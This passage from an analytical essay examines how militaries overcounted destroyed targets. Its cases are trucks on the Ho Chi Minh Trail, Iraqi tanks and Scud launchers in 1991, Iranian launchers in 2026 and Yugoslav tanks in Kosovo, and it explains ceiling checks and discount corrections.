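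When the Air Force's Pacific headquarters raised the same discrepancy in May 1970, the Seventh Air Force answered that the estimate was invalid because the enemy was using many roads without sensors. This was plausible, since South Vietnamese troops who entered Laos in 1971 found more usable roads and trails than anyone had expected. But the defence undermined the Seventh Air Force's own estimate, made with the same kind of sensors, that about 12 percent of the cargo entering the trail in 1970–71 came out at the southern end. If the sensors missed thousands of trucks entering Laos, they could also have missed many leaving it.

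The best defence of the truck claims comes from the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, who found a rough correspondence between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. He did not think this proved the claims, only that the gap was too small to discredit them from the start. The match is good for 1969–70, when crews claimed about 6,300 trucks destroyed. Nalty puts imports at just under 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. The match is much harder to see for 1970–71, when claims rose to more than 16,000. Imports are also ambiguous evidence of losses, because an army may buy trucks for a new offensive. North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972, and four fifths of the Soviet trucks it had ordered in 1971 arrived at least six weeks before that.

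### Checking a claim against a ceiling

An assessor can sometimes reject a claim without battlefield evidence because the claimed loss exceeds what the enemy had. In February 1971, South Vietnamese troops invaded Laos with American air support to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail near the town of Tchepone. Their general staff told President Nguyen Van Thieu that the operation had destroyed more than 170,000 tons of enemy ammunition, and attributed half of it to B-52 strikes.

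By American estimates, 160,000 tons of supplies, including rice and fuel as well as ammunition, had entered Laos from North Vietnam in three dry-season campaigns. The troops who drove the trucks and guarded the road had used some of these supplies, and others had gone on to South Vietnam or been bombed earlier. For the claim to be true, the invaders would have had to find more ammunition in one corner of Laos in about six weeks than the whole trail had received in three seasons.

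The ceiling was only an estimate, and the sensors behind it missed traffic, but the claim is implausible even after correcting for that. If the sensors had missed half of everything and the real figure was 320,000 tons, the South Vietnamese would still have had to destroy more than half of three seasons' supplies, all of it ammunition. American headquarters cut the claim to about 20,000 tons. That is below the ceiling but not necessarily accurate, and it is still a third of what the sensors recorded entering Laos that entire season.

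The same method can be applied to the reported number of enemy killed, which was more than 13,600 for the operation. If two men were wounded for each one killed, a lower proportion than the South Vietnamese reported for themselves, enemy casualties would have come to about 40,000, more than the entire force that North Vietnam sent into the battle. Even with one wounded for each man killed, the total would have been over 27,000, which is hard to reconcile with the strength of the North Vietnamese attacks in the last days. The analysts needed only an estimate of the enemy force's size and a plausible ratio of wounded to killed.

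A ceiling check compares the number of trucks a unit claims to have destroyed with the number that existed, so it catches only claims above that total. A unit that destroys 10 trucks out of 1,000 and claims 500 will pass. The check is still useful because it does not depend on what the reporter saw.

### Cutting the truck claims by a fixed share

American officials who distrusted the truck figures usually just cut them. Senate subcommittee staff wrote in April 1971 that most officials, including Air Force officers, took off something like 30 percent. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) cut pilots' claims by 75 percent, a figure that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary. For 1970–71, the 30 percent cut leaves about 14,600 trucks and the 75 percent cut leaves about 5,200.

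The larger discount looks surprisingly good against the estimates of how many trucks entered Laos and did not come back.

| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | A quarter of the claims | Trucks that entered Laos and did not return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | 9,982 | 2,496 | up to 2,100 |
| 1970–71 | 20,926 | 5,232 | about 6,000 |

This supports discounting the claims. The sensors undercounted, so the last column is uncertain, but even if the true losses were twice the figures there, a quarter of the claimed number would have been closer to them than the full number.

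However, a discount is valid only for the counting rule it was calculated under. Under the loose gunship rule, cutting the 16,226 trucks "destroyed" by 75 percent leaves about 4,060. Under the stricter rule, the count for the same season is about 10,700, and the same cut leaves about 2,680. An official who kept applying the discount after the rule changed would have wrongly concluded that the campaign had become a third less effective.

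### Iraqi tanks in 1991

Twenty years later the United States built a discount into its official count. Iraq had occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and in January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing the Iraqi army there and in southern Iraq. US Central Command (CENTCOM), under General Norman Schwarzkopf, planned to start the ground attack once aircraft had cut that army's combat power by half, as measured by the number of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery pieces.

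Frostic (1994), in *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations*, a study for the Air Force by the research organisation RAND, describes how CENTCOM divided the work. Its Army and Marine headquarters kept the score, although most of the cameras and aircraft that could check a strike belonged to the Air Force. They had no agreed method at the start and worked one out while the bombing went on. The rule they finally adopted credited

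- one third of the kills claimed by pilots of the A-10, a slow attack aircraft
- half of those claimed by crews of the F-111F and F-15E, which dropped laser-guided bombs
- every kill confirmed by a photograph or by a ground liaison officer, an Army officer who worked with the air units.

The crews with laser-guided bombs presumably got the higher fraction because they often had infrared recordings of the impact. Frostic notes that a near miss could look like a kill even on these recordings. The rule had no fraction for the B-52, whose crews dropped large loads of unguided bombs and could rarely claim a particular tank.

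Intelligence agencies in Washington made their own, lower estimates. On 15 February the DIA put the damage to one division of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, at two thirds of the Army's figure. On 21 February the CIA told President George H. W. Bush that it could validate only one eighth of the kills that the Army headquarters claimed. Of 24 tanks claimed by A-10 pilots, the Army would have credited 8, and the CIA could have validated 1 if the one-eighth share held for A-10s.

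These figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because the CIA's was closer to a minimum, while the Army's was an attempt at a best estimate. The seven eighths that could not be validated were not necessarily false, since a tank with its crew compartment burned out and its hull intact may look undamaged in a picture from high above. But the President had to decide whether to launch a ground war, and neither figure came with an estimate of how far it might be wrong.

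Two years after the coalition's ground attack on 24 February, investigators for the House Armed Services Committee compared CENTCOM's figures for three Republican Guard divisions with photographs of the battlefield. CENTCOM had credited aircraft with 388 tanks in those divisions before the ground attack, but the investigators could confirm only 166 from the photographs. That is a claim ratio of 2.3, even after the Army's discounts. If the CIA's one eighth had held for these divisions, its figure would have been about 49, less than a third of the number the investigators accepted, so the CIA's estimate was probably much too low.

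Later counts of wrecks could not settle the figure for the whole army. By the ceasefire, coalition tanks had destroyed vehicles in many Iraqi positions, and Iraqi crews had abandoned other vehicles intact. A tank found burned out on 1 March might have been destroyed in either the air campaign or the ground war.

Despite the shortfall, Iraq's front-line infantry collapsed almost at once. On the night of 22 February, F-111F crews claimed more than 100 artillery pieces in one Iraqi division, none of which the Army had credited when the ground war began. The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993) records that the Iraqi guns did not fire when American troops broke through there. Bombing had also cut off much of the food, water and ammunition going to the front, and Frostic thinks perhaps half of the Iraqi troops deserted. The tank count overstated the destruction,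 but it left out these other effects and so may have understated what the bombing achieved.

The counting rule also changed the bombing. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, Lieutenant General Charles Horner, the coalition's air commander, felt compelled to send some of his most accurate bombers after individual tanks to satisfy the damage criteria. Ground commanders, meanwhile, were asking for B-52 strikes, which frightened Iraqi soldiers but did not count toward those criteria.

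### Why a fixed discount fails

In the invented example of 1,000 attacks, dividing claims by 2.7 overstated results once successes became rarer. It understates them when successes become more common. If the same crews, who recognise 90 percent of their successes and claim 20 percent of their failures, really destroy *K* targets, then

claims = 0.9 × *K* + 0.2 × (1,000 − *K*) = 200 + 0.7 × *K*

Suppose a better weapon raises real kills from 100 to 300, but claims rise only from 270 to 410. Headquarters divides claims by 2.7, so its estimate rises from 100 to 152. It sees an improvement of about half when kills have tripled, and might well decide that the weapon isn't worth the money.

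The trouble is the constant 200 in the formula, which does not shrink or grow with real kills. A correction has to subtract it before scaling anything. Rearranging the formula gives

*K* = (claims − 0.2 × attacks) / 0.7

which returns exactly 300 when claims are 410. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires headquarters to know how many attacks its crews made, which it does, and how often they mistake a failure for a kill, which it usually doesn't.

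Suppose headquarters believes the mistake rate is 20 percent when it is really 15. With 300 real kills, the crews claim 375 and the formula gives 250, which is much closer than the 139 from dividing by 2.7. With only 20 real kills, the crews claim 165 and the formula gives minus 50. When few attacks succeed, a small error in the estimated mistake rate distorts the result too much for the formula to be useful, so someone has to check the targets independently.

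The right fraction also changes as bombing continues, because more of the vehicles in an area are already destroyed, and a crew that cannot tell will bomb some of them again. If 40 percent of a division's tanks are wrecks that look intact, 100 perfect hits spread evenly across the division add only 60 kills. A fixed fraction would then overstate the results of the later weeks. In the earlier example it hid an improvement, so headquarters cannot assume that the error is always in the same direction.

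A fixed discount also punishes honest units. Under the one-third rule, a squadron that claims only the ten tanks it is sure of, and did destroy all ten, gets credit for three or four, while a squadron that claims thirty for the same ten kills gets credit for ten. Once pilots know the fraction, even truthful units have a reason to be less careful about what they claim.

Still, headquarters in 1991 had to use some number, and raw claims were a poor alternative. In the 1,000-attack example, dividing claims by 2.7 gives a more accurate count than the raw claims if fewer than about 260 attacks succeed, and a less accurate one above that. At 300 kills, the raw claims are 110 too high and the discounted figure is 148 too low. The case for discounting is clearer in Iraq. If all 388 credited tanks in the three Republican Guard divisions had come from discounted claims, crews would have originally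 claimed between 776 and 1,164, or roughly five to seven times the 166 that the photographs supported. Photographs had already confirmed some of the 388, so the true multiple was probably lower, but the Army's rule almost certainly removed a large part of the error.

### Success rates and missing targets

A better correction needs accurate success rates, which were hard to establish even for the best-documented aircraft of the war, the F-117. This stealth aircraft dropped laser-guided bombs on heavily defended targets and recorded the impacts on video. After the war the Air Force and the manufacturer reported that 80 percent of its bombs had hit. In 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reviewed the records and found that about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting documents or conflicted with other data. Excluding those hits lowered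 the rate to about 55 percent.

The GAO also calculated success as a share of planned attacks. The 80 percent figure was a share of bombs dropped, and on about a quarter of planned attacks the F-117 dropped nothing, often because of cloud. Multiplying 55 and 80 percent by the three quarters that did release a bomb gives the GAO's estimate that between 41 and 60 percent of planned attacks succeeded. This was still very good by the standards of earlier wars. But a planner who needed ten targets destroyed and relied on the 80 percent figure would have scheduled 12 or 13 attacks instead of the 17 to 25 needed.

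The planners' list of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons sites was incomplete. A week into the bombing, President Bush said that it had put Saddam Hussein out of the nuclear bomb-building business for a long time. The list had contained two nuclear sites when the war began, but after the ceasefire United Nations inspectors found more than twenty connected with the nuclear programme. Destroying both listed sites would have counted as 100 percent success, though they made up at most 10 percent of the sites the inspectors found. The inspectors also found tens of thousands of chemical munitions that had survived the bombing. Iraq's main biological weapons factory, at Al Hakam, was not on the list, and the coalition never bombed it. Iraq hid the factory's purpose until 1995, and the inspectors had it demolished in 1996.

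## The hunt for mobile missile launchers in Iraq and Iran

Planners knew about Iraq's Scud missile launchers but could not find them, whereas they missed most of its nuclear sites because they did not know the sites existed. The Scud was a Soviet ballistic missile, and Iraqi engineers had doubled its range to about 600 kilometres by adding fuel and cutting the warhead to under 180 kilograms. Half of the modified missiles could be expected to land more than two kilometres from their target, and General Schwarzkopf called them militarily insignificant.

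Iraq began firing Scud missiles at Israeli cities on 18 January 1991, hoping to draw Israel into the war. Washington feared that the coalition's Arab members would leave if Israel joined, so air commanders who considered the Scud a poor weapon came under great pressure to stop the launches and to show that they were stopping them. Iraq fired all its Scuds from mobile launchers, heavy trucks that carried a missile, raised it upright and launched it.

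### How a launcher escaped

Planners knew before the war of 28 fixed launchers in western Iraq, and they sent aircraft to bomb them on the first night. Iraq never used these launchers. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) concluded that much, perhaps most, of the mobile force had left its bases by the end of August 1990. Analysts had noticed vehicles disappearing a few at a time but could not find where they had gone.

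Planners next hoped to catch launchers while their crews prepared to fire. Rosenau's *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001), a RAND study, reports that Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to prepare. The Iraqis had cut this to less than half an hour. They also avoided radio and radar emissions that would have revealed their position, and probably received their orders by telephone line or courier. The Air Force survey judged the chance of finding and destroying a launcher from the air before it fired to be "very close to nil" at the start of the war.

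Satellites detected the launches, and a British commando sergeant said he could see the fireball from thirty miles away. But more than 80 percent of launches took place at night, and the crews drove off within minutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992), a launcher could be five miles away in ten minutes, which left a pilot with a circle of 78 square miles to search. After twenty minutes at the same speed, the circle would cover 314 square miles. The Iraqis launched near main roads, so the area worth searching was smaller, but on a road the launcher was one heavy truck among many.

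Knowing where to look did not help much either. In late 1990 the Air Force ran a trial, Touted Gleam, in which crews used infrared sensors to search for a real Scud launcher at night. They had its exact coordinates and still found it almost impossible to spot, especially when the missile lay flat. During the war, F-15E crews generally could not find a launcher even when told which square mile a missile had just left. Crews on patrol saw 42 launches but located the launcher well enough to drop bombs only eight times. If all eight attacks had succeeded, they would have accounted for a tenth of the launchers that aircrews eventually claimed to have destroyed.

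Confirming a kill was even harder. Patrols typically flew above 15,000 feet and, as in Laos, seldom had troops nearby to inspect the wreck. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) points out that Iraq could quickly move or hide a destroyed or damaged launcher, so an empty site did not prove that the aircrew had missed.

### What the bombs hit

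Aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, including flights by planes that carried sensors instead of bombs. About 1,000 of these were patrols whose crews found no launcher and bombed something else. That left roughly 1,460 strikes on Scud targets of all kinds. Nearly half hit fixed sites or structures where launchers might be hiding, such as culverts and overpasses, and about 30 percent hit factories and other support facilities. Crews reported only about 215 strikes, or 15 percent, as attacks on mobile launchers.

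They claimed to have destroyed around 80 launchers in those attacks. A later U.S. Department of Defense paper gives the number reported struck as 100.

Crews in Laos often couldn't tell whether they had destroyed a truck. The Scud hunters, by contrast, probably did destroy many of the vehicles they reported, but most of those vehicles were not launchers. Some were decoys. UN inspectors who later supervised the destruction of Iraq's best decoys said that nobody could tell them from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards, even on the ground. Others were fuel tankers and similar trucks, which looked much like launchers on infrared and radar.

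On 30 January, Central Command showed reporters video from an F-15E and said that at least three, and possibly seven, of the vehicles were mobile launchers. Ten days earlier, Schwarzkopf had said he saw little point in sending troops to look for "nine, maybe ten trucks". If both statements had been right, one mission would have destroyed roughly a third to three quarters of Iraq's mobile launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey found it far more likely that the vehicles were commercial fuel trucks. The video was good evidence that the bombs had hit the vehicles, but viewers also took it as evidence that the vehicles were launchers.

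An invented example shows how easily this happens. Suppose an area contains 3 launchers in the open, 300 ordinary trucks and 10 good decoys. Crews recognise 90 percent of launchers, are fooled by 90 percent of decoys and mistake only 5 percent of trucks for launchers. On average, they will attack 2.7 launchers, 9 decoys and 15 trucks. If every bomb hits, they will claim about 27 launchers but destroy fewer than three, a claim ratio of almost 10. More accurate bombs would not lower that ratio, because every false claim comes from misidentifying a target.

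The decoys matter less in this example than the trucks. Without any decoys the ratio would still be 6.6, because there are a hundred trucks for every launcher. Iraq gained much of its protection by operating its launchers among other traffic.

The timing of the launches also counts against the claims. More than four in five Scud launches came at night, but the A-10s, which hunted Scuds mainly by day, claimed 51 launchers, well over half of the total. They may have found launchers in their daytime hiding places, but the survey suggests that some of their kills may have been launchers for the Frog, a smaller battlefield rocket.

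### The commandos' claims

Soldiers on the ground should have been better witnesses than pilots. Britain's Special Air Service (SAS) was searching western Iraq by 20 January, and American special forces joined it on 7 February. They moved at night and hid by day. They could call in aircraft when they found a target, but Rosenau reports that bombs took 50 minutes or more to arrive. Some SAS teams therefore attacked vehicles themselves with shoulder-fired missiles or explosives.

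Senior American officers credited their teams with as many as a dozen launchers, and the Air Force survey recorded nine to eleven claims. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* (1992) repeats an account that commandos found nine launchers under one bridge on the Baghdad–Amman highway. Another team reported a site where Iraqis were preparing to fire up to 29 missiles at once, and the site was destroyed.

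The commandos got closer than the aircrews did, but seldom to within 25 yards, the distance at which they could recognize a decoy. SAS teams also inspected some targets that aircraft had already hit. American teams did not, because they expected Iraqi troops to be nearby. No one surveyed the strike sites before UN inspectors arrived after the war, and the inspectors instead counted the launchers Iraq still had.

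### Counting the survivors

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its missiles and launchers to the UN, and it declared 19 mobile launchers. Inspectors destroyed ten and confirmed that the Iraqis had destroyed the other nine. Those 19 had survived the bombing, so the coalition cannot have destroyed more than Iraq's starting number minus 19.

Nobody knows how many mobile launchers Iraq had at the start of the war. Schwarzkopf had said 20, the Air Force survey gave the high twenties to mid-thirties as a plausible range, and planners worked with 36, which the Pentagon later considered too low. The table compares each figure, and a generous 50, with the combined claim of 90 launchers destroyed, about 80 by aircrews and 10 by commandos.

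| Launchers at the start | Most that the coalition could have destroyed | Lowest possible claim ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 90 |
| 28 | 9 | 10 |
| 36 | 17 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 31 | 2.9 |

Even in the bottom row, about two-thirds of the claims match no destroyed launcher. The real ratios of claims to destroyed launchers were probably higher, because some UN inspectors suspected that Iraq was still hiding a few launchers, which would lower the number the coalition could have destroyed.

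This ceiling check also exposed the ammunition claims from Laos, and it would have worked during the war too. Once claims passed 36, either some were false or the estimate of Iraq's launchers was wrong.

In 1992 the inspectors, including William Ritter, a former Scud analyst from Schwarzkopf's headquarters, said they could find no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers. Time reported that American commanders had announced the destruction of 16, while Iraq maintained that the coalition had hit none. The UN had no evidence to disprove Iraq's account.

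Iraq lied to the inspectors about other weapons, so its word alone is weak evidence. But it had a reason to overstate its launcher losses, since a government that wanted to keep launchers secretly could have said that American bombs had destroyed them. National pride could also have led it to understate the losses, and "no hard evidence" does not prove that the number was zero. The Air Force's survey allowed that aircraft and commandos might have destroyed a handful, but found no indisputable proof that aircraft alone had destroyed even one. That finding deserves extra weight because the Air Force commissioned the survey of its own campaign.

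The Defense Intelligence Agency had reached a similar view in 1991. Its analysts reviewed the available images and a limited amount of gun-camera film and concluded that many of the reported kills were look-alike vehicles. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, the same audit that questioned the F-117's hit rate, listed mobile Scuds, nuclear sites and the Republican Guard as the targets where success was hardest to measure.

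### Whether the hunt reduced launches

Once officials could no longer defend the number of kills, they proposed a different measure. Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams said in June 1992 that "the body count on Scud missiles is not the only measure of effectiveness". He argued that what mattered was whether the coalition had interrupted or slowed the launches. Iraq had fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days of the war and slightly more than one a day in the remaining 33.

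This argument is serious because the missiles did their harm when they landed, so keeping a crew in hiding was nearly as good as destroying its launcher. The hunt also forced Iraqi crews away from sites they had surveyed in advance and into less suitable places. But officials chose the launch rate as their indicator after the results were in, and other things could have lowered it.

Destroyed launchers are the least likely explanation for the fall in launches. The 19 launchers known to have survived could have kept up five missiles a day by each firing about once every four days, and the later rate of one or two a day by each firing about once every two weeks. Iraq had many more launchers than it needed at either rate, so it could have lost a third of them without launching fewer missiles. The launch rate is therefore almost no evidence of how many launchers the coalition destroyed.

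Iraq had not run out of missiles either. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 1992 that Pentagon analysts believed it still had at least 250. The two main remaining explanations are that the hunt made firing too dangerous or that Iraq chose to fire less, but the timing of the launches doesn't clearly support either. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, Iraq made 33 of its 88 launches in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and the other 55 in the next 36 days, or 1.5 a day. Launches were lowest in the third and fourth weeks, rose in the fifth, and in the last eight days were about as numerous as in the second week. The largest salvo, meaning the most missiles fired within three minutes, also returned to about its second-week size in the fifth week. If the patrols were suppressing the crews, this recovery suggests the crews had partly learned to cope with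 them.

The first week may also be a misleading baseline. Iraq was trying to provoke Israel quickly, so it might well have fired as many missiles as it could at the outset and then slowed down regardless of what its enemy did. Analysts therefore compared the 1991 launches with those of 1988, when Iraq was at war with Iran and nobody was hunting the launchers. Iraq fired about 190 modified Scuds at Iranian cities in roughly eight weeks that year, and its weekly rate in 1991 was about 35 percent lower. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought that the anti-Scud effort had contributed to the drop but said the figures "cannot be viewed as conclusive", because Iraq had different aims in the two wars.

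A better test compares launches from two parts of Iraq in 1991. Iraq fired at Israel from the west, where the commandos operated, and at Saudi Arabia from the south, where large numbers of Iraqi troops kept the commandos out. If the commandos were suppressing launches, launches should have become less frequent in the west than in the south. Rosenau found that after the first week Iraq fired at Israel and at the Arab states at roughly the same rate, and concluded that the commandos had not seriously reduced the threat.

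Defense Intelligence Agency analysts, by contrast, found that launches from western Iraq, where the hunt was exceptionally intense, fell to four a week after the second week and made up a steadily shrinking share of the total. This is hard to reconcile completely with Rosenau's finding, although launch rates in the two regions could be roughly equal over five weeks even if the western share fell towards the end. The findings also address different questions, since aircraft patrolled both regions and Rosenau's comparison tests only what the commandos added. The shrinking western share might also mean that Iraq was aiming more of its missiles at the armies gathering in Saudi Arabia.

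The hunt probably reduced launches, though nobody can now separate its effect from that of Iraq's own choices. Committing elite troops and the best strike aircraft also seems to have helped persuade Israel to stay out of the war, regardless of how many launchers they destroyed. Keeping Israel out was the main reason for the hunt.

### Iranian launches in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and from early on the official American account relied on launch rates. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 12 March lists about 6,000 targets struck and more than 90 vessels damaged or destroyed, but no figure for launchers. Two days earlier, General Caine had announced the 83 percent fall in drone launches. As discussed above, Grieco objected that this measured Iran's behavior rather than what it still had.

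Iran's main attack drone is even harder to hunt than a Scud. The Shahed-136 weighs about 200 kilograms and takes off from an angled rail on a pickup truck. It needs no special launcher or storage building, so a warehouse full of Shaheds can look the same from above as an empty one. Grieco gives prewar estimates of Iran's stock ranging from several thousand to well above 10,000. Iran had fired more than 2,000 by mid-March. Without counting any destroyed by bombs, that would leave up to 2,000 if Iran started with 4,000, or up to 8,000 if it started with 10,000. An 83 percent fall in daily launches is compatible with either figure.

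Grieco also thought Iran seemed to be managing its stocks rather than running short, because it had struck military bases first, then logistics and communications, and then energy facilities. That inference was based on ten days of fighting, but the launches did continue. On 11 March, the day after Caine's briefing, Iran carried out what it called its 37th wave of attacks.

By 19 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reported that both missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90 percent. His figure was useful for deciding how many interceptors the Gulf states would need that week, but it had the same limits as Caine's.

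### Launchers under the rubble

In April, the press began to publish estimates of the launchers themselves. After five weeks of bombing, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that American intelligence believed about half of Iran's launchers were intact (*US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*). Israeli military officials put the operational share at 20 to 25 percent. The Pentagon's spokesman called the CNN report "completely wrong" and said the military was far ahead of schedule.

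Most of the large gap between the American and Israeli figures may come from how each side counted launchers trapped underground. Iran keeps many launchers in tunnels and caves. When a bomb collapses the entrance, the launcher inside can't fire, but it may be undamaged. Israel left these launchers out of its count of survivors, while the American total may have included them.

Suppose that it did and that the two countries otherwise agreed. For every 100 launchers that Iran had before the war, the position would then have been as follows:

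| | Launchers |
|---|---|
| Able to fire | 20–25 |
| Buried or cut off but not destroyed | 25–30 |
| Destroyed | about 50 |

On these assumptions, both counts are correct and half the launchers were destroyed. Israel's figure reflects what Iran could fire that week, while the American figure also includes buried launchers it might dig out. Reading the Israeli figure as 75 to 80 percent destroyed would overstate the destruction by 50 to 60 percent, even if no pilot or analyst had made a false report. CNN's sources said only that the American total "may" include buried launchers, so the overlap could be smaller and some of the gap could be ordinary disagreement.

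The official results announced when a ceasefire began in early April were ambiguous in the same way. Caine said that American forces had struck more than 450 missile storage sites and that over 80 percent of Iran's missile facilities were gone. *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) accepted that the campaign had severely degraded Iran's missile force, but noted that Caine did not separate destroyed sites from damaged or buried ones. It estimated that between 20 and 50 percent of the launchers had survived. By then Iran had begun digging out its bunkers.

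In May, The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) carried a New York Times report on newer classified assessments that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Al Arabiya's *US intelligence says Iran retains major missile capabilities* (2026) reports from the same assessments that Iran had kept about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and a similar share of its prewar missiles, and that about 90 percent of its underground storage and launch facilities were at least partly working again.

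Digging can explain why facilities came back into use so quickly, but it cannot fully explain why the American estimate of launchers rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. If the April figure already included every buried launcher, clearing a tunnel would not have added any. Either the April count left some out, Iran repaired or built launchers within a few weeks, or the analysts were wrong in one of the two months. Whatever the reason, American intelligence had apparently written off about 20 of every 100 launchers in April that were back in its count by May.

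Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that decades of Iranian investment in deep, redundant tunnels made a full damage assessment nearly impossible. Analysts can see a collapsed entrance in overhead photographs but not what is behind it, and a country that expects bombing has good reason to prepare other entrances.

The most recent estimates, from November 2026, are of missiles instead of launchers. American intelligence estimated with low confidence that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Stephen (2026), in *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?*, adds an Israeli estimate of more than 1,500. A Western official told Bloomberg that Iran had at least 1,700 and could build about 50 a month, which The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli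 strikes* describes as roughly half its prewar capacity. In March, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had said that Iran could no longer produce ballistic missiles.

These figures come too late to check the claims made in the spring. If Iran has built 50 missiles a month since the ceasefire, about 350 of the 1,700 are new and around 1,350 survived the bombing. If production restarted only in the autumn, more survived. Any missiles Iran has fired since April would also change the estimate.

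Iran's evidence needs the same caution as that of its enemies. In November the Revolutionary Guard released video of an underground "missile city" that seemed to be full of missiles and launchers. A government that wants to deter another attack benefits from appearing to have lost little. Outsiders cannot tell from a video whether every missile is real, or whether the same ones have appeared in earlier films.

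The argument over launchers in Iraq narrowed considerably once UN inspectors counted 19 of them. No ground survey of the Iranian sites exists, and the published estimates rest on satellite images, intercepted signals, informants and anonymous officials. The American and Israeli claims about destroyed launchers are therefore disputed, and some look too high, but nobody has refuted them as the UN's count refuted the claims of 1991.

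## The dispute over tanks destroyed in Kosovo

After its 1999 air war over Kosovo, NATO sent a team to survey the ground, but people still disagreed about what the bombing had destroyed. Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, the larger part of what remained of Yugoslavia. When peace talks failed, NATO began bombing on 24 March to make the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, end his forces' violence against the Albanians. He expelled hundreds of thousands of them from their homes and accepted NATO's terms only after more than ten weeks.

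NATO's leaders had publicly ruled out a ground invasion, so the only troops fighting the Yugoslavs on land were the guerrillas of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA). Aircraft had therefore almost certainly destroyed any burned-out Yugoslav tank, whereas a coalition tank might have destroyed an Iraqi one in 1991. But without a serious threat on the ground, the Yugoslavs could scatter their tanks and hide them under trees and in villages. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Army, reports that only 21 of the campaign's 78 days had good weather. Pilots generally stayed above 10,000 or 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made it harder to tell a tank from a truck.

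### The counts from June to September 1999

Kozaryn's *Allied Force Chief Cites Success* reported that General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, advised reporters during the war against "battle damage bean counting". NATO's briefers still gave counts. DVIDS, the US military's media service, carried one briefer's claim that NATO had struck 312 tanks, guns and armoured personnel carriers, about a third of the heavy forces in Kosovo.

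On 10 June, as the bombing stopped, the Pentagon gave its first overall total. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, claimed around 120 tanks, about 220 armoured carriers and up to 450 artillery and mortar pieces, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing*. Shelton's chart did not specify whether NATO had destroyed these weapons, damaged them or only attacked them, but William Cohen, the Secretary of Defense, told reporters that NATO had destroyed more than half of the artillery in Kosovo and more than a third of the armoured vehicles.

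Six days later the commander of the Yugoslav Third Army, Lieutenant General Nebojsa Pavkovic, said that he had lost 13 tanks, 6 armoured carriers and 27 artillery pieces. Pavkovic was an unreliable source, since he also said that his air defences had shot down 47 NATO aircraft, when NATO had lost two to enemy fire. But the retreat made the Pentagon's figures look doubtful too. Fisk (1999) reported in *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving Kosovo in the first stage of the withdrawal alone. Clark later estimated that the Yugoslavs had had about 350 there. If both numbers are right, NATO destroyed at most about 100 tanks, minus any that left in the following days.

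In July the Munitions Effectiveness Assessment Team (MEAT), a group of 30 to 35 specialists, searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. It found the wrecks of 14 tanks, 12 self-propelled guns, 18 armoured carriers and 20 artillery pieces. A self-propelled gun is an artillery piece on its own tracks, and pilots would have reported one as a tank. In September, Clark and Brigadier General John Corley of the US Air Force presented NATO's own study, which credited aircraft with 93 tanks.

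| | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon briefing, June | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Wrecks found by MEAT, July | 26 | 18 | 20 |
| NATO study, September | 93 | 153 | 389 |

Pavkovic's total was too low. He had admitted losing six carriers, but MEAT found 18 wrecked. Over all three columns, MEAT found 64 wrecks against his 46. Part of the difference may be Interior Ministry police vehicles, which he might not have counted as army losses.

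### How 26 wrecks became 93 tanks

Some later accounts give 93 as the ground team's own count. In fact the team's wrecks supplied only 26 of the 93, and NATO's analysts accepted the other 67 on different evidence. Pilots had reported 181 hits on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the breakdown that NATO published:

- 26 matched a wreck on the ground
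- 67 had support from other evidence
- 19 repeated another report
- 9 were hits on decoys
- 60 could not be confirmed.

Corley had about 200 people working on this for nine weeks. They started from 1,955 mission reports of hits on mobile targets of all kinds and looked for at least one other source to support each. That source could be cockpit video, images from before and after the strike, an interview with the airman who directed the attack, an informant, or something MEAT found at the site.

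The most thorough defence of this work is Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by Rebecca Grant, a consultant to the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign. Grant pointed out that analysts in 1991 had faced more than 41,000 strikes on Iraqi forces, whereas Corley's team had fewer than 2,000 reports. The team could check these one by one instead of cutting each aircraft type's claims by a fixed fraction, as the Army had done in Iraq. It rejected nearly half of the reports. Some of those were probably true, and the Air Force thought that about 60 more tanks had probably been hit.

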